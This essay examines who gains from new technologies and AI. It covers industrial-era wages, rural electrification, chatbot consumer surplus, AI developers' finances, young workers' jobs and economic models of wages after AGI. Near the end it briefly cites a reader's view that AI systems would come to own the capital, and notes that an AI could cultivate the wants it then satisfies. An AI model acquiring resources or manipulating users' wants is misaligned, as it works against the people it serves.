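Crafts therefore sees this as a period of slow growth rather than one in which the rich took the gains. In 1820, half a century after the first important inventions, output per worker was only 16 per cent higher than in 1770, and real earnings were 12 per cent higher. The population was also growing so fast that, judging by earlier experience, wages should have fallen by about a quarter.

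Crafts probably has the better case on shares, because the later data suit the question better. But he and Allen differ little on living standards. Average real earnings rose only 12 to 18 per cent between 1780 and 1840, so someone who lived through those sixty years would have seen little improvement, whether the cause was employers' greed or slow technical progress.

### Demand for workers and their power to bargain

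In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology doesn't automatically raise wages. They think workers have shared in the gains only when the technology made an additional worker more valuable to employers and workers had enough power to claim part of that value.

The first condition is easy to miss because output per worker can rise while the demand for workers falls. If a new loom lets a mill make the same cloth with half the staff, output per worker doubles, but the owner has no reason to compete for weavers. Railways, by contrast, needed drivers, clerks and engineers, and opened markets for other industries that also hired workers.

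The cotton gin shows why the second condition matters. It made separating cotton fibre from seed much quicker, which greatly increased the demand for labour on plantations in the American South. Because the workers were enslaved, planters met that demand by buying more people and driving them harder. Acemoglu and Johnson contrast this with Britain in the later nineteenth century, when new industries needed workers and reforms gave those workers unions and votes.

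In the *Wealth of Nations*, Adam Smith noted that an employer in a dispute could usually live on his savings for a year or two, while many workers couldn't last a week. The law also let employers band together but forbade workers to do so. He thought workers did well when the demand for labour kept growing, because employers then bid against one another and workers had no need to band together. Wages were higher in the fast-growing American colonies than in England, even though England was richer.

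Crafts's paper predates *Power and Progress*, but it answers a similar reading of the Industrial Revolution in earlier work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. If the labour share hardly moved, then workers' weakness can't have cost them much of the national income, and wages rose slowly because productivity did. The timing also somewhat weakens the argument about bargaining. On Crafts's figures, real earnings grew slightly faster than output per worker between 1830 and 1860, before most working men could vote and before Parliament gave trade unions a secure legal status in 1871.

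Acemoglu and Johnson could reply that bargaining helped decide not only pay but also how long people worked, whether children worked and whether towns had clean water. On wages alone, the British evidence seems to favour Smith's emphasis on demand. But the plantations show that demand did nothing for people who weren't free to leave, so workers needed at least some power even where employers badly needed them.

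### How electricity reached American farms

Electricity, which OpenAI uses as an analogy for AI, had reached almost every major town and city in the United States by 1930, mostly through companies that sold it for profit. But only 3.2 per cent of farms had electricity in 1925 and 10 per cent in 1930, according to *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013). The Depression then slowed progress, and about nine in ten rural homes still had no electricity in 1935.

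Electricity worked well on farms, but the customers lived too far apart. A mile of line cost about $2,000 and, on a typical rural project, served about three customers, who were often poor. Farmers wanted electricity, but their demand wasn't "effectual" in Smith's sense.

In 1935 the federal government created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) to lend money for rural lines. It offered 25-year loans at about 3 per cent interest, half the usual rate, on condition that the borrower charged low prices. Many private utilities thought such projects would lose money and didn't apply, so about 90 per cent of the funds went to non-profit cooperatives owned by their customers. Some companies sent representatives to farmers' meetings to raise fears about what would happen if a cooperative failed, though a farmer risked only a $5 membership fee.

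Besides lending, the REA drafted a model law for cooperatives, trained their managers and helped them negotiate for wholesale power. By the agency's own account, its engineers cut the cost of a mile of line from $2,000 to $850. By 1940 it had financed connections to over 956,000 farms, more than the total with power in 1935. By 1950 more than 90 per cent of farms had electricity.

Kitchens and Fishback measured the effects by comparing how counties that received more or less REA money changed through the 1930s. The loans raised crop output and helped prevent falls in land values and in the number of farms, but did little for other local businesses. The same counties had shown no matching differences in the 1920s, before the loans, which makes it more likely that the loans caused the change. Rural counties that got power early also grew faster for decades after the rest of the country had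 caught up. The programme was cheap. The low interest amounted to a subsidy of 18 to 26 per cent of the loans' value when the REA made them, but borrowers repaid nearly all of the money.

Electricity reached people in towns largely as a by-product of the pursuit of profit, while for most farmers it was an intended benefit of public policy. The farmers' ownership of the cooperatives also partly secured that benefit. But private companies had developed the equipment and built most of the grid to which the cooperatives connected. They might also have reached most farms eventually, since the proportion with power had tripled in the five years before the Depression. Remote farms had to wait under the public programme too, because the REA wanted its money back and so favoured areas near existing lines.

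Altman and Pachocki don't mention the federal programme. With it included, their analogy supports public lending and customer ownership at least as well as it supports relying on the companies that build the technology.

Power lines alone may not be enough either. Masselus et al. (2024) followed 41 communities in rural Rwanda that had been on the electricity grid for up to ten years. Almost half of the households were still unconnected, and those with power used little of it, with no increase over time. An American dairy farmer could use electricity to cool milk and sell more of it, which helped pay for the connection. A household that can't afford a refrigerator, and has nothing to sell that needs one, gets little more than electric light. A free account with an AGI could likewise be worth little to someone with no money to act on its advice.

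### The conditions, stated as tests

Earlier technologies benefited most people as a by-product under certain conditions, and we can check whether those conditions hold as AGI develops. Any check needs a set date, because people judging the Industrial Revolution in 1840 would have reached a very different verdict from those judging it in 1900. Ten years is a reasonable period, since few people can wait much longer for a lost income to return.

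1. Providers need the custom of ordinary people, who have money to spend. The test is whether AGI developers earn most of their revenue from households and from firms that sell to households, or from governments and other AI companies.
2. Rivals can copy the product or enter the market. If so, the price of a given AI capability should keep falling towards the cost of supplying it, and customers should be able to switch without losing their records or tools.
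3. Employers need workers. The real pay of a typical worker should then rise roughly in line with output per worker. AGI threatens this condition most directly, and with it people's spending money.
4. Workers can leave, organise and vote. The evidence would be something they won after an employer or a government had refused it, such as shorter hours or a share in the profits from automation.
5. Where serving people doesn't pay, somebody else covers the cost, and the recipients can afford to make use of what they get. Here the thing to count is how much poor people use AGI and what they gain from it, since the number with an account would miss the problem that Masselus et al. found in Rwanda.

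## Who is gaining from AI so far?

By the end of 2026, the clearest gains from AI had gone to its users and to the chip maker NVIDIA. The leading developers were still losing money, although their shares had made some people very rich. Overall employment had held up, but young people were struggling to find work in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks.

### What chatbots are worth to their users

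Most people pay nothing for AI chatbots, so sales figures miss most of what users get from them. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) instead estimated how much money Americans would want in return for going without. The researchers asked each user whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the answers, they estimated what share of users would keep their access at each price, and from that the average value of access. This value is net of subscription fees, because anyone who gives up a paid subscription also saves the fee.

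In March 2026, the average value per user was $124.50 a month, based on about 1,900 respondents, up from $98 in July 2025. For an estimated 115 million American users, that makes a consumer surplus of about $172 billion a year. Collis and Brynjolfsson had earlier estimated $97 billion for 2024, in an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the latest figure, $183 billion for July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, and the value per user fell slightly.

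Users' valuations of AI varied widely around the average. Half of users in March would have given up AI for a month for about $11, while 12 per cent refused even $500. If every user had valued it at about $11, the total would have been about $16 billion rather than $172 billion, so most of the measured gain goes to a minority. These people use AI often, but they aren't especially rich. Higher income went with only slightly higher valuations, and a college degree made no clear difference.

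The total could be wrong in either direction. Nobody had to give up AI, and people often misjudge what they would do for money. The $500 limit probably makes the estimate too low, because some users would have wanted more. But each respondent imagined going without AI while everyone else kept it. A student might demand $200 because her classmates would still have help with their essays, though she would lose much less if the whole class went without. Adding up answers like hers overstates what society gains. The researchers also left out harms such as the loss of expertise.

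Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $172 billion estimate with about $14 billion in worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI in 2025. They conclude that users receive most of the value, much as Nordhaus found for earlier innovations. That is probably right for now, but the comparison overstates users' share, because nearly half of the respondents used AI for work and the revenue figure excludes what businesses pay. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic alone had revenue of $33.2 billion, most of it from businesses.

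### Who pays for free access

OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 per cent of those who use it each week, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, more than nine in ten of whom pay nothing. In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, a loss of about $9 per weekly user, though some of that money presumably went on research rather than on answering questions. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts the loss at $13.5 billion, probably because that figure includes costs that OpenAI leaves out of its adjusted figures.

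Free users are therefore gaining partly at investors' expense. OpenAI also benefits, since a free user may later subscribe and can see advertisements in the meantime. By early December, advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $3 billion a year, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. But if investors lose patience, OpenAI could show more advertisements or restrict free access, and users would have no right to object. Their benefit is a by-product of OpenAI's attempt to build a profitable business.

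Competition gives users some protection. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that respondents used an average of 2.6 AI products, and that people who used ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude valued AI about equally. This suggests an ordinary user could switch without losing much. Business customers also have a choice. OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, after a lukewarm response to its GPT-6.2 model, and Anthropic overtook it in sales during 2026.

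List prices are a poor guide to whether a given capability is getting cheaper. OpenAI set the price of GPT-6.1 Terra at half that of two other models in its range, but Terra is meant for routine work such as processing invoices, so its lower price doesn't show that difficult work has become cheaper.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what developers can charge. If an open-weight model matches a company's best product six months after that product's release, the company has only about six months to charge much more than the product costs to run. This protects customers even if the leading companies stop competing on price, as long as somebody keeps paying to train models and give them away.

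### The developers' losses and their shareholders' gains

A headline profit or loss can reveal little about a company's finances, as Anthropic's results show. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months to September, about three times the company's revenue. But roughly $94.3 billion of that was an accounting charge on notes that Anthropic had sold to raise money and that investors could exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss, although it paid out no cash.

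The operating loss, which excludes that charge, was much smaller, at $693 million in the first half of the year according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). PYMNTS gives $567 million for the third quarter. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* notes that revenue had grown very quickly, from only $4.59 billion in all of 2025.

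Investors nevertheless valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November, and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in its latest financing. These valuations are based on expected future profits, and Anthropic doesn't yet make an operating profit. To give investors a return of 8 per cent a year on $2 trillion, it would need to earn about $160 billion a year, assuming its profits never grew.

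Such bets can change in value quickly. On their first day of trading, Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026) and closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). On a valuation of $2 trillion, a fall of that size removes about $260 billion, but it did not make Claude any less useful to its customers. The shares later fell below the $83 offer price, and by early December they were 45 per cent above it.

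Some shareholders have already turned their gains into cash. Before the listing, each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell about $250 million of shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That money came from the buyers, who will lose money if the company disappoints. The founders' stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, but their value, like that of the OpenAI Foundation's holdings, still depends mostly on how the companies perform.

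Even if investors are right about future profits, society may gain less than shareholders do. Suppose an insurer pays its clerks $10 million a year and replaces them with an AI service that costs $6 million. The AI company gains $6 million in revenue and the insurer saves $4 million, but the clerks lose $10 million in pay, and customers' claims go through as before. Society's gain depends on whether the clerks find other useful work and on what it costs to run the AI, but the AI company's share price would rise regardless.

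### NVIDIA's profits

NVIDIA is already profiting from AI. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a net profit of $65.3 billion, or 56 cents on every dollar of sales. Almost all the revenue came from chips and equipment for data centres. Its profit was more than twice the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic over nearly the same three months. The company returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders that quarter.

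NVIDIA's profit also complicates the claim that users receive nearly all of the value from AI. Its worldwide profit in one quarter is more than a third of the estimated yearly consumer surplus from AI in the United States. Nordhaus's 2.2 per cent was an average, and NVIDIA may be keeping a far larger share of the value it creates.

NVIDIA's future profits are less certain, because its customers are buying chips in the hope of income they don't yet have. Anthropic has committed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, including $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Some of its suppliers are also helping to finance it. NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom were among the buyers of $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing. If AI services earn less than investors expect, NVIDIA will keep its past profits but will probably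 sell fewer chips.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data throughout. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much AI could help with or take over their tasks.

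They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, it rose by about 4 per cent.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent between 2022 and 2026 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. For every 100 young workers in each group in 2022, there were 89 in the exposed group and 110 in the other by 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this as a gap of 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. The gap arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

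The 19 per cent is a gap between more and less exposed occupations, not an estimate of jobs lost to AI, and it could count some people twice. If a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a job in a less exposed occupation instead, the more exposed group loses a worker and the less exposed group gains one, so the gap widens although the graduate is employed.

Critics have also proposed other causes. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and made it more expensive for firms to expand. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

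The effect of remote work is harder to separate from that of AI, because AI can often help with jobs that people can do entirely on a computer. Employers may hesitate to hire beginners who will work from home, since experienced colleagues can't easily supervise and train people they rarely meet. This would reduce the hiring of young people in the same occupations even if AI had no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap remains when they adjust for the amount of remote work in each occupation. But if nearly every job highly exposed to AI can also be done from home, that adjustment depends on the few that can't.

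Their strongest evidence that AI played a role is that young workers' employment fell mainly where people used AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people mostly used it to assist their own work. A general reluctance to train people remotely wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody has shown how much. The gap shrinks when the researchers allow for education, and exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces much of that difference to education, health care and public administration. Still, SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring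 in the United States and Britain.

### More code and more value

People who keep their jobs, especially programmers, may produce much more with AI. Anthropic says its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote 90 per cent of contributions in September. These are the company's figures about its own product, and the amount of code is a poor measure of what customers receive. A program can do the same job with a thousand lines or ten thousand, and engineers may throw much of the new code away.

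Anthropic's revenue per employee rose far less, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. Even that increase may not have come from the extra code, because the company also had many more customers and much more computing capacity. The public gains only when additional code becomes software that people use and find better than what they had. If testing, approval and finding customers take as long as before, users may hardly notice that engineers are writing code many times faster.

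Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had so far adjusted to AI through hiring rather than base pay. Their pay figures exclude bonuses and shares, so could miss large gains for some staff at technology companies.

### Rich and poor countries

Most ChatGPT users clearly live outside the United States, the country that earns most from AI. The consumer-surplus estimate covers 115 million Americans, about a tenth of the number of people who use ChatGPT each week. The comparison is rough, because the American figure leaves out people over 64 and includes users of other chatbots, but the gap is too large for this to change the conclusion. The weekly total doesn't show how many users live in poor countries, or how much ChatGPT helps them.

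The income goes to far fewer places. OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA are all American companies, as are most of the suppliers that will receive Anthropic's $900 billion. Exceptions include the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, which also bought shares in Anthropic. A user in Nairobi may gain a good deal from ChatGPT, but her subscription fee goes to a company in San Francisco, and Kenya's government may collect little or no tax on that company's profits. Unless Kenyans own shares in AI companies, they gain only as users and through whatever AI does for Kenyan businesses.

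Consumer surplus would be a misleading way to compare users' gains across countries. A nurse in a poor country might rely on a chatbot every day in a clinic with no doctor and still give it up for $20, because $20 would feed her family for a week. An American who uses the same chatbot to plan holidays might refuse $100. In dollars the American gains at least five times as much, but the nurse's patients would probably lose more than the American would without the chatbot. A better comparison would track how people's health, schooling and income change when they get access, as Masselus et al. did with electricity in Rwanda.

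### What current figures can say about AGI

The consumer-surplus surveys take people's incomes as given. If AGI took over an accountant's job, she might value her chatbot more than before because she needed it to look for work. The surveys would then record a larger gain without subtracting her lost salary.

The payroll studies would also be harder to repeat. Several prominent studies compare employment across occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, according to Brookings, an American research institute, but AGI would leave few unexposed occupations for comparison. If employers stopped hiring in nearly every occupation at once, the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs might even narrow. Researchers would then have to look at total employment, wages and the labour share, and would find it harder to distinguish the effects of AI from those of a recession.

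Steady employment now is weak evidence that people would keep their jobs once AGI existed. An accountant whose software does nine-tenths of her work may be more valuable than before, because her employer still needs her for the rest. If the software can also do the remaining tenth, her employer may not need her. Current figures are more useful for showing whether the conditions that let people gain from earlier technologies are weakening.

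## What would people earn if machines could do nearly all paid work?

If software could do all of an accountant's work, she might still find a job, but her pay would then depend on the cost of replacing her with a machine. Economists have begun to model this situation, and in most of their models, output grows enormously and the owners of machines receive most of the income. The models differ on whether pay would rise or fall.

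### Bottleneck and supplementary work

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AGI can do every kind of paid work if it has enough compute, including physical work through machines it controls. This is broader than definitions of AGI that cover only mental tasks. The paper also assumes that the world's stock of compute keeps growing without limit.

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing energy, moving goods and doing science, must keep expanding for the economy to grow. *Supplementary* work is useful, but the economy can grow without more of it. His examples include crafts, literature and hospitality.

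Suppose AGI multiplied the output of everything except electricity a hundredfold, while only people ran power stations. The shortage of power would hold everything else back, and electricity prices would rise until it was worth using compute to run the stations. By this reasoning, AGI ends up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it. By contrast, an economy can grow a hundredfold without a hundred times as many waiters, so it may never be worth using compute to replace them.

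Some readers will doubt that AGI could replace therapists or nurses, because patients want a human being. Restrepo replies that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor. This argument is persuasive for medicine but less so for wedding singers, whose audiences may want a person as well as a good performance.

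### How compute sets the wage

Compute is limited at any moment, so using it for one job means giving up what it could have produced elsewhere. In Restrepo's model, this cost sets the wage of anyone whose work AGI also does:

W = A × CEU

W is the worker's wage. CEU stands for "compute-equivalent units", the compute needed to replace her in the most compute-intensive task she could do. A is the value of what one more unit of compute would produce.

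Suppose, using invented numbers, that replacing an accountant for an hour takes 20 units of compute, and that each unit would produce $1.50 of output elsewhere. Her wage is then 20 × $1.50, or $30 an hour. If she asked for $35, her employer would use compute instead. If she were earning $25, another firm could offer her a little more and still save money on compute.

In this model, a waiter whose work nobody automates earns less than the formula gives. If he cost more than the compute that could replace him, the restaurant would replace him. Doing work that only people do therefore doesn't lead to ever-rising pay.

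Under this formula, if AI became ten times more efficient at everything, the accountant would still earn $30, because replacing her would take a tenth as many units of compute but each unit would produce ten times as much. If AI became ten times more efficient only at accounting, replacing her would take 2 units and her wage would fall to about $3, unless she could move to other work.

Suppose the economy has 100 workers like her and 8,000 units of compute. Together the workers are worth 2,000 units, so they produce a fifth of the output and receive a fifth of the income. The following invented figures show what happens as compute grows.

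| Units of compute | Output per hour | Total wages per hour | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | $15,000 | $3,000 | 20% |
| 80,000 | $123,000 | $3,000 | 2.4% |
| 800,000 | $1,203,000 | $3,000 | 0.25% |

Nobody's pay falls, but the labour share heads towards zero because everything else grows.

This could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second for a human brain, and about 10²¹ for all the world's computers combined. On those figures, computing capacity would have to grow about 8,000-fold to match even the low estimate for eight billion brains. If it doubled every year, that would take about 13 years.

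### Restrepo's floor under total wages

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they could earn their old wages. If wages outside were lower, moving people into the zone would raise total output, which cannot happen in a competitive economy that already uses everyone where they produce most.

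This reasoning applies to workers' total income, so individuals could still lose. A translator could lose most of her income while a plumber gained more than she lost. How suddenly she would lose it depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually even when the AI methods are ready, and workers have time to move to other jobs. If compute is plentiful and a new method suddenly works, firms adopt it at once. When AGI learns the last task that a group of workers could do better, their pay then drops immediately to the cost of the compute that replaces them. AI companies are committing enormous sums to chips, which suggests that compute is scarce for now. That makes gradual automation more likely, but a breakthrough in one field could still cause abrupt losses there.

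Wages would do better if AGI could also do scientific research. Without AGI, the number of scientists limits how fast knowledge grows. With it, knowledge grows with compute and makes both machines and workers more productive. Restrepo finds that output then grows (1 + 1/β) times as fast as compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grew by 20 per cent a year and β were 2 (again invented numbers), knowledge would grow by 10 per cent a year and output by 30 per cent. His formula implies that the accountant's wage would grow as fast as knowledge, at 10 per cent a year. She would soon be rich by today's standards, even as the labour share kept shrinking.

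### Why wages collapse in other models

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find a much worse outcome for workers. They rank tasks by how complex they are for a machine and assume that machines can do more complex tasks each year. At first this helps workers, who can concentrate on the remaining tasks while machines do the others cheaply. But if automation continues faster than people build machines, too many workers compete for the remaining tasks, and their pay falls.

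Wages can rise for a long time before they fall. In one of their examples, where capital is plentiful and tasks depend heavily on one another, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then drop by about 85 per cent before machines can do 91 per cent. Someone watching wages during the rise would have no reason to expect the drop.

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures:

- If some tasks always remain too hard for machines and automation is slow, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages keep up.
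- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete.
- If that takes only five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves many hard tasks behind, wages collapse but begin to recover around the ninth year, once people have built enough machines to make labour scarce again.

In the two futures with full automation, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year while wages stay flat.

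These results differ from Restrepo's because the papers compare AGI with different starting points. Restrepo compares it with an economy that has no compute. Korinek and Suh start with machines already doing about 61 per cent of tasks, so their workers earn extra because they are scarce relative to machines. Full automation removes that extra pay. Their starting values imply that the wage falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 to 0.5, which is also what a worker in their model would earn with no automation. Restrepo's floor under wages therefore holds in their model too, but it is the wage of people working without machines. For anyone earning a living today, Korinek and Suh's comparison is more useful.

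Korinek and Suh agree with Restrepo that automated science could raise wages, even after a collapse. They also find that growth could accelerate until output became infinite in a finite time. Restrepo doesn't get this result because he takes the growth of compute as given, whereas they let people invest the extra output in more machines. They don't expect infinite output in practice, because the economy would run short of something it couldn't make.

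A government could also slow automation. In their 20-year scenario, doing so from about the fourteenth year keeps wages rising. Little output is lost at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost all of what it could have produced. Letting automation continue and compensating workers from the extra output would leave everyone better off, provided the workers were actually paid.

Wages might also hold up if people reserved a large number of jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. But people might stop insisting on human judges if machines proved much fairer.

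### Scarce land and energy

Limited supplies of land, minerals and energy further weaken the case for high wages. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that earns a tenth of all income to their model, wages eventually fall even in the scenario with slow automation. They peak after about ten years, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a machine that does the same work.

Restrepo accepts that his argument about a zone without AGI fails here, because people in the zone would have to bid for land and power against firms that could use them far more productively. He expects AGI to help by expanding the supply of energy and usable land. He adds that wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise in total. But people who own none of those resources could be worse off.

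### Comparative advantage and the horse

Economists often answer fears about automation with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as they differ in how much of one good they give up to make another.

Suppose a robot can bake 600 loaves or sew 100 shirts in a day, while Ana can bake 6 loaves or sew 3 shirts. Each shirt sewn means 6 fewer loaves from the robot, but only 2 fewer from Ana. The robot's owner will therefore trade up to 6 loaves for one of her shirts. If many owners compete for her shirts, Ana can get nearly 18 loaves for a day's sewing, which is nearly three times what she could have baked.

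Then the robot learns to sew 600 shirts a day. It now gives up only one loaf of baking for each shirt it sews, so nobody will trade Ana more than one loaf for a shirt. She could earn 3 loaves a day by sewing or 6 by baking, so she switches to baking. She still gains from trade, because she can swap her 6 loaves for 6 shirts and could sew only 3 herself. But her income has fallen by two-thirds, to 6 loaves a day.

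Ana grows wheat on a rented field. A robot could grow far more there, so the robot's owner outbids her for the lease and she goes back to sewing for 3 loaves a day. If she needs 5 loaves a day to live, she can't survive on her pay. Comparative advantage still holds, since without trade she would have three shirts and no bread, but it guarantees only that, given what she has, she is better off trading than not trading.

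Something similar happened to working horses when engines replaced them on farms and roads in the twentieth century. A horse could still pull a plough, but a farmer would pay no more for its work than it cost to do the same job by tractor. Once that cost fell below the price of feed and stabling, farmers stopped keeping horses. In Restrepo's formula, the cost of the compute needed to do a person's work limits their wage in the same way, and nothing in the formula keeps that wage above the cost of living.

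The comparison with horses is a sound warning about wages. In one respect it understates the risk, because engines left people plenty of work that needed thought, and AGI could do that work too. It is a much weaker prediction of what would happen to people, because horses depended entirely on being useful to their owners. People can own the machines, vote for a pension or live on a relative's income, so they could be comfortable even if their work were worth very little.

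### When income depends on ownership

If wages no longer supported most people, their incomes would depend heavily on what they owned. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without end because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel say they think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

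In the past, they argue, accumulating capital lowered the return on it and raised the pay of people who could use it. A carpenter gets little from a third hammer, so extra hammers were worth little without more carpenters. Once robots can use the hammers, capital can keep earning a good return however much of it there is.

Americans would enter such an economy with very unequal wealth. About a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Much of what poorer families own is a house, which Trammell and Patel consider nearly useless for taking part in an AI boom. The price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might at least be useful as a site for a robot factory.

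The gaps would then widen. If two families start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows by 2 per cent a year after spending while the other grows by 10 per cent, then after 50 years the first will be 2.7 times its original size and the second 117 times. Richer families may also earn more on each dollar, because the fastest-growing companies are often private and sell shares only to large investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 to 19 per cent since 2000.

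Poor countries could lose as well. They have been catching up by bringing in equipment that makes their plentiful workers more productive, but this stops working when equipment no longer needs workers. Oil or minerals would help a few of them, but natural resources account for only about 5 per cent of world income.

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for the rich, could keep inequality from becoming extreme. They claim that pay would be tiny compared with the income of people who own the machines, but have since clarified that they are not predicting poverty wages and that pay might even be very high.

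### Replies to Trammell and Patel

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) thinks a labour share of zero is an extreme case. He points out that it requires machines to be perfect substitutes for people or capital to grow for ever. Capital grows for ever only if new machines always earn enough to cover wear and obsolescence and to reward people for saving. A shortage of land could prevent that, as could fast progress in AI, which makes last year's chips obsolete. Capital's share might therefore stop at 60 or 70 per cent, leaving labour with a substantial income that a tax on capital could reduce.

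In Korinek and Suh's simulation, growth depends heavily on how quickly machines become obsolete. Their machines produce half their own value each year and lose a tenth of it, which allows output to grow by 18 per cent a year. Trammell and Patel cite a finding that AI chips lose about 30 per cent of their value a year. At that rate, Korinek and Suh's formula gives growth of 8 per cent, and growth stops if machines lose 46 per cent of their value a year.

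Trammell and Patel's main worry doesn't depend on labour's share of income falling to zero, which Albrecht rightly calls a special case. Even if that share fell by half, a family with no investments would quickly fall behind the owners of capital, although its own pay might rise.

Other critics doubt that today's owners would keep their wealth. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the essay's argument depends on an unstated assumption that the world will stay stable, keep supporting human life and let fortunes pass to descendants. One of the essay's readers argued that AI systems would probably end up owning the capital, because a fast transition creates new kinds of assets that AIs would understand better than people. If so, shares would be a poor substitute for wages even for the rich. Both this prediction and the assumption that today's property rights would survive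 such an upheaval unchanged are speculative.

### Stevenson's two fears

In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson worries that many people may miss out on the gains for a long time, as happened in early industrial Britain, and that people may lose purpose and status even if their incomes rise. She doesn't fear a shortage of output.

Her first fear follows from how income affects life satisfaction. Both across and within countries, equal percentage rises in income go with roughly equal rises in satisfaction. Raising one person's income from $10,000 to $20,000 therefore does about as much for their satisfaction as raising another's from $1 million to $2 million, at a hundredth of the cost. If the gains from AGI went mostly to people who were already rich, average satisfaction would rise very little relative to the extra output.

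Money contributes much less to a sense of purpose. People in poor countries are more likely than people in rich ones to say that their lives have meaning, but this difference disappears once researchers account for religion. In Japanese surveys, people who volunteer and take part in their communities report a stronger sense that life is worth living, while income makes only a small difference.

Stevenson's most interesting precedent is housework. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners took over much of the hard labour in the twentieth century, but at first people raised their standards instead of gaining free time. American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965. Many felt that their work had lost its point, which the writer Betty Friedan called "the problem that has no name". Women's participation in paid work then rose from under a third to about 60 per cent by the end of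 the century.

This precedent is only partly reassuring, because many women found their new role in paid jobs, which AGI would make harder to find. Stevenson proposes more recognition and support for roles such as carer, neighbour, coach and volunteer. That would help give people purpose, but carers would still need an income. Work also matters more to some people than to others. Stevenson cites research in which lower-income workers felt more purpose after they retired, so some people might lose little by giving up their jobs if they kept their pay.

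### What would count as value

If wages and prices became poor guides to how people were doing, economists would need another measure. Keyun Ruan of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program proposes one in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*. She would value a product or policy by how much it adds to people's lasting ability to live well, compared with what would have happened without it. Her measure would also give weight to who benefits. A gain in one area couldn't make up for a severe loss in another, so cheaper entertainment wouldn't offset a collapse in people's health.

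Sales figures already don't capture most of what people gain from free chatbots, and Ruan sees other ways that prices could fail to reflect benefits. A monopolist might charge a great deal for something that leaves its users worse off. An AI could also become very good at satisfying wants it had encouraged, so even happy customers would be weak evidence of a benefit.

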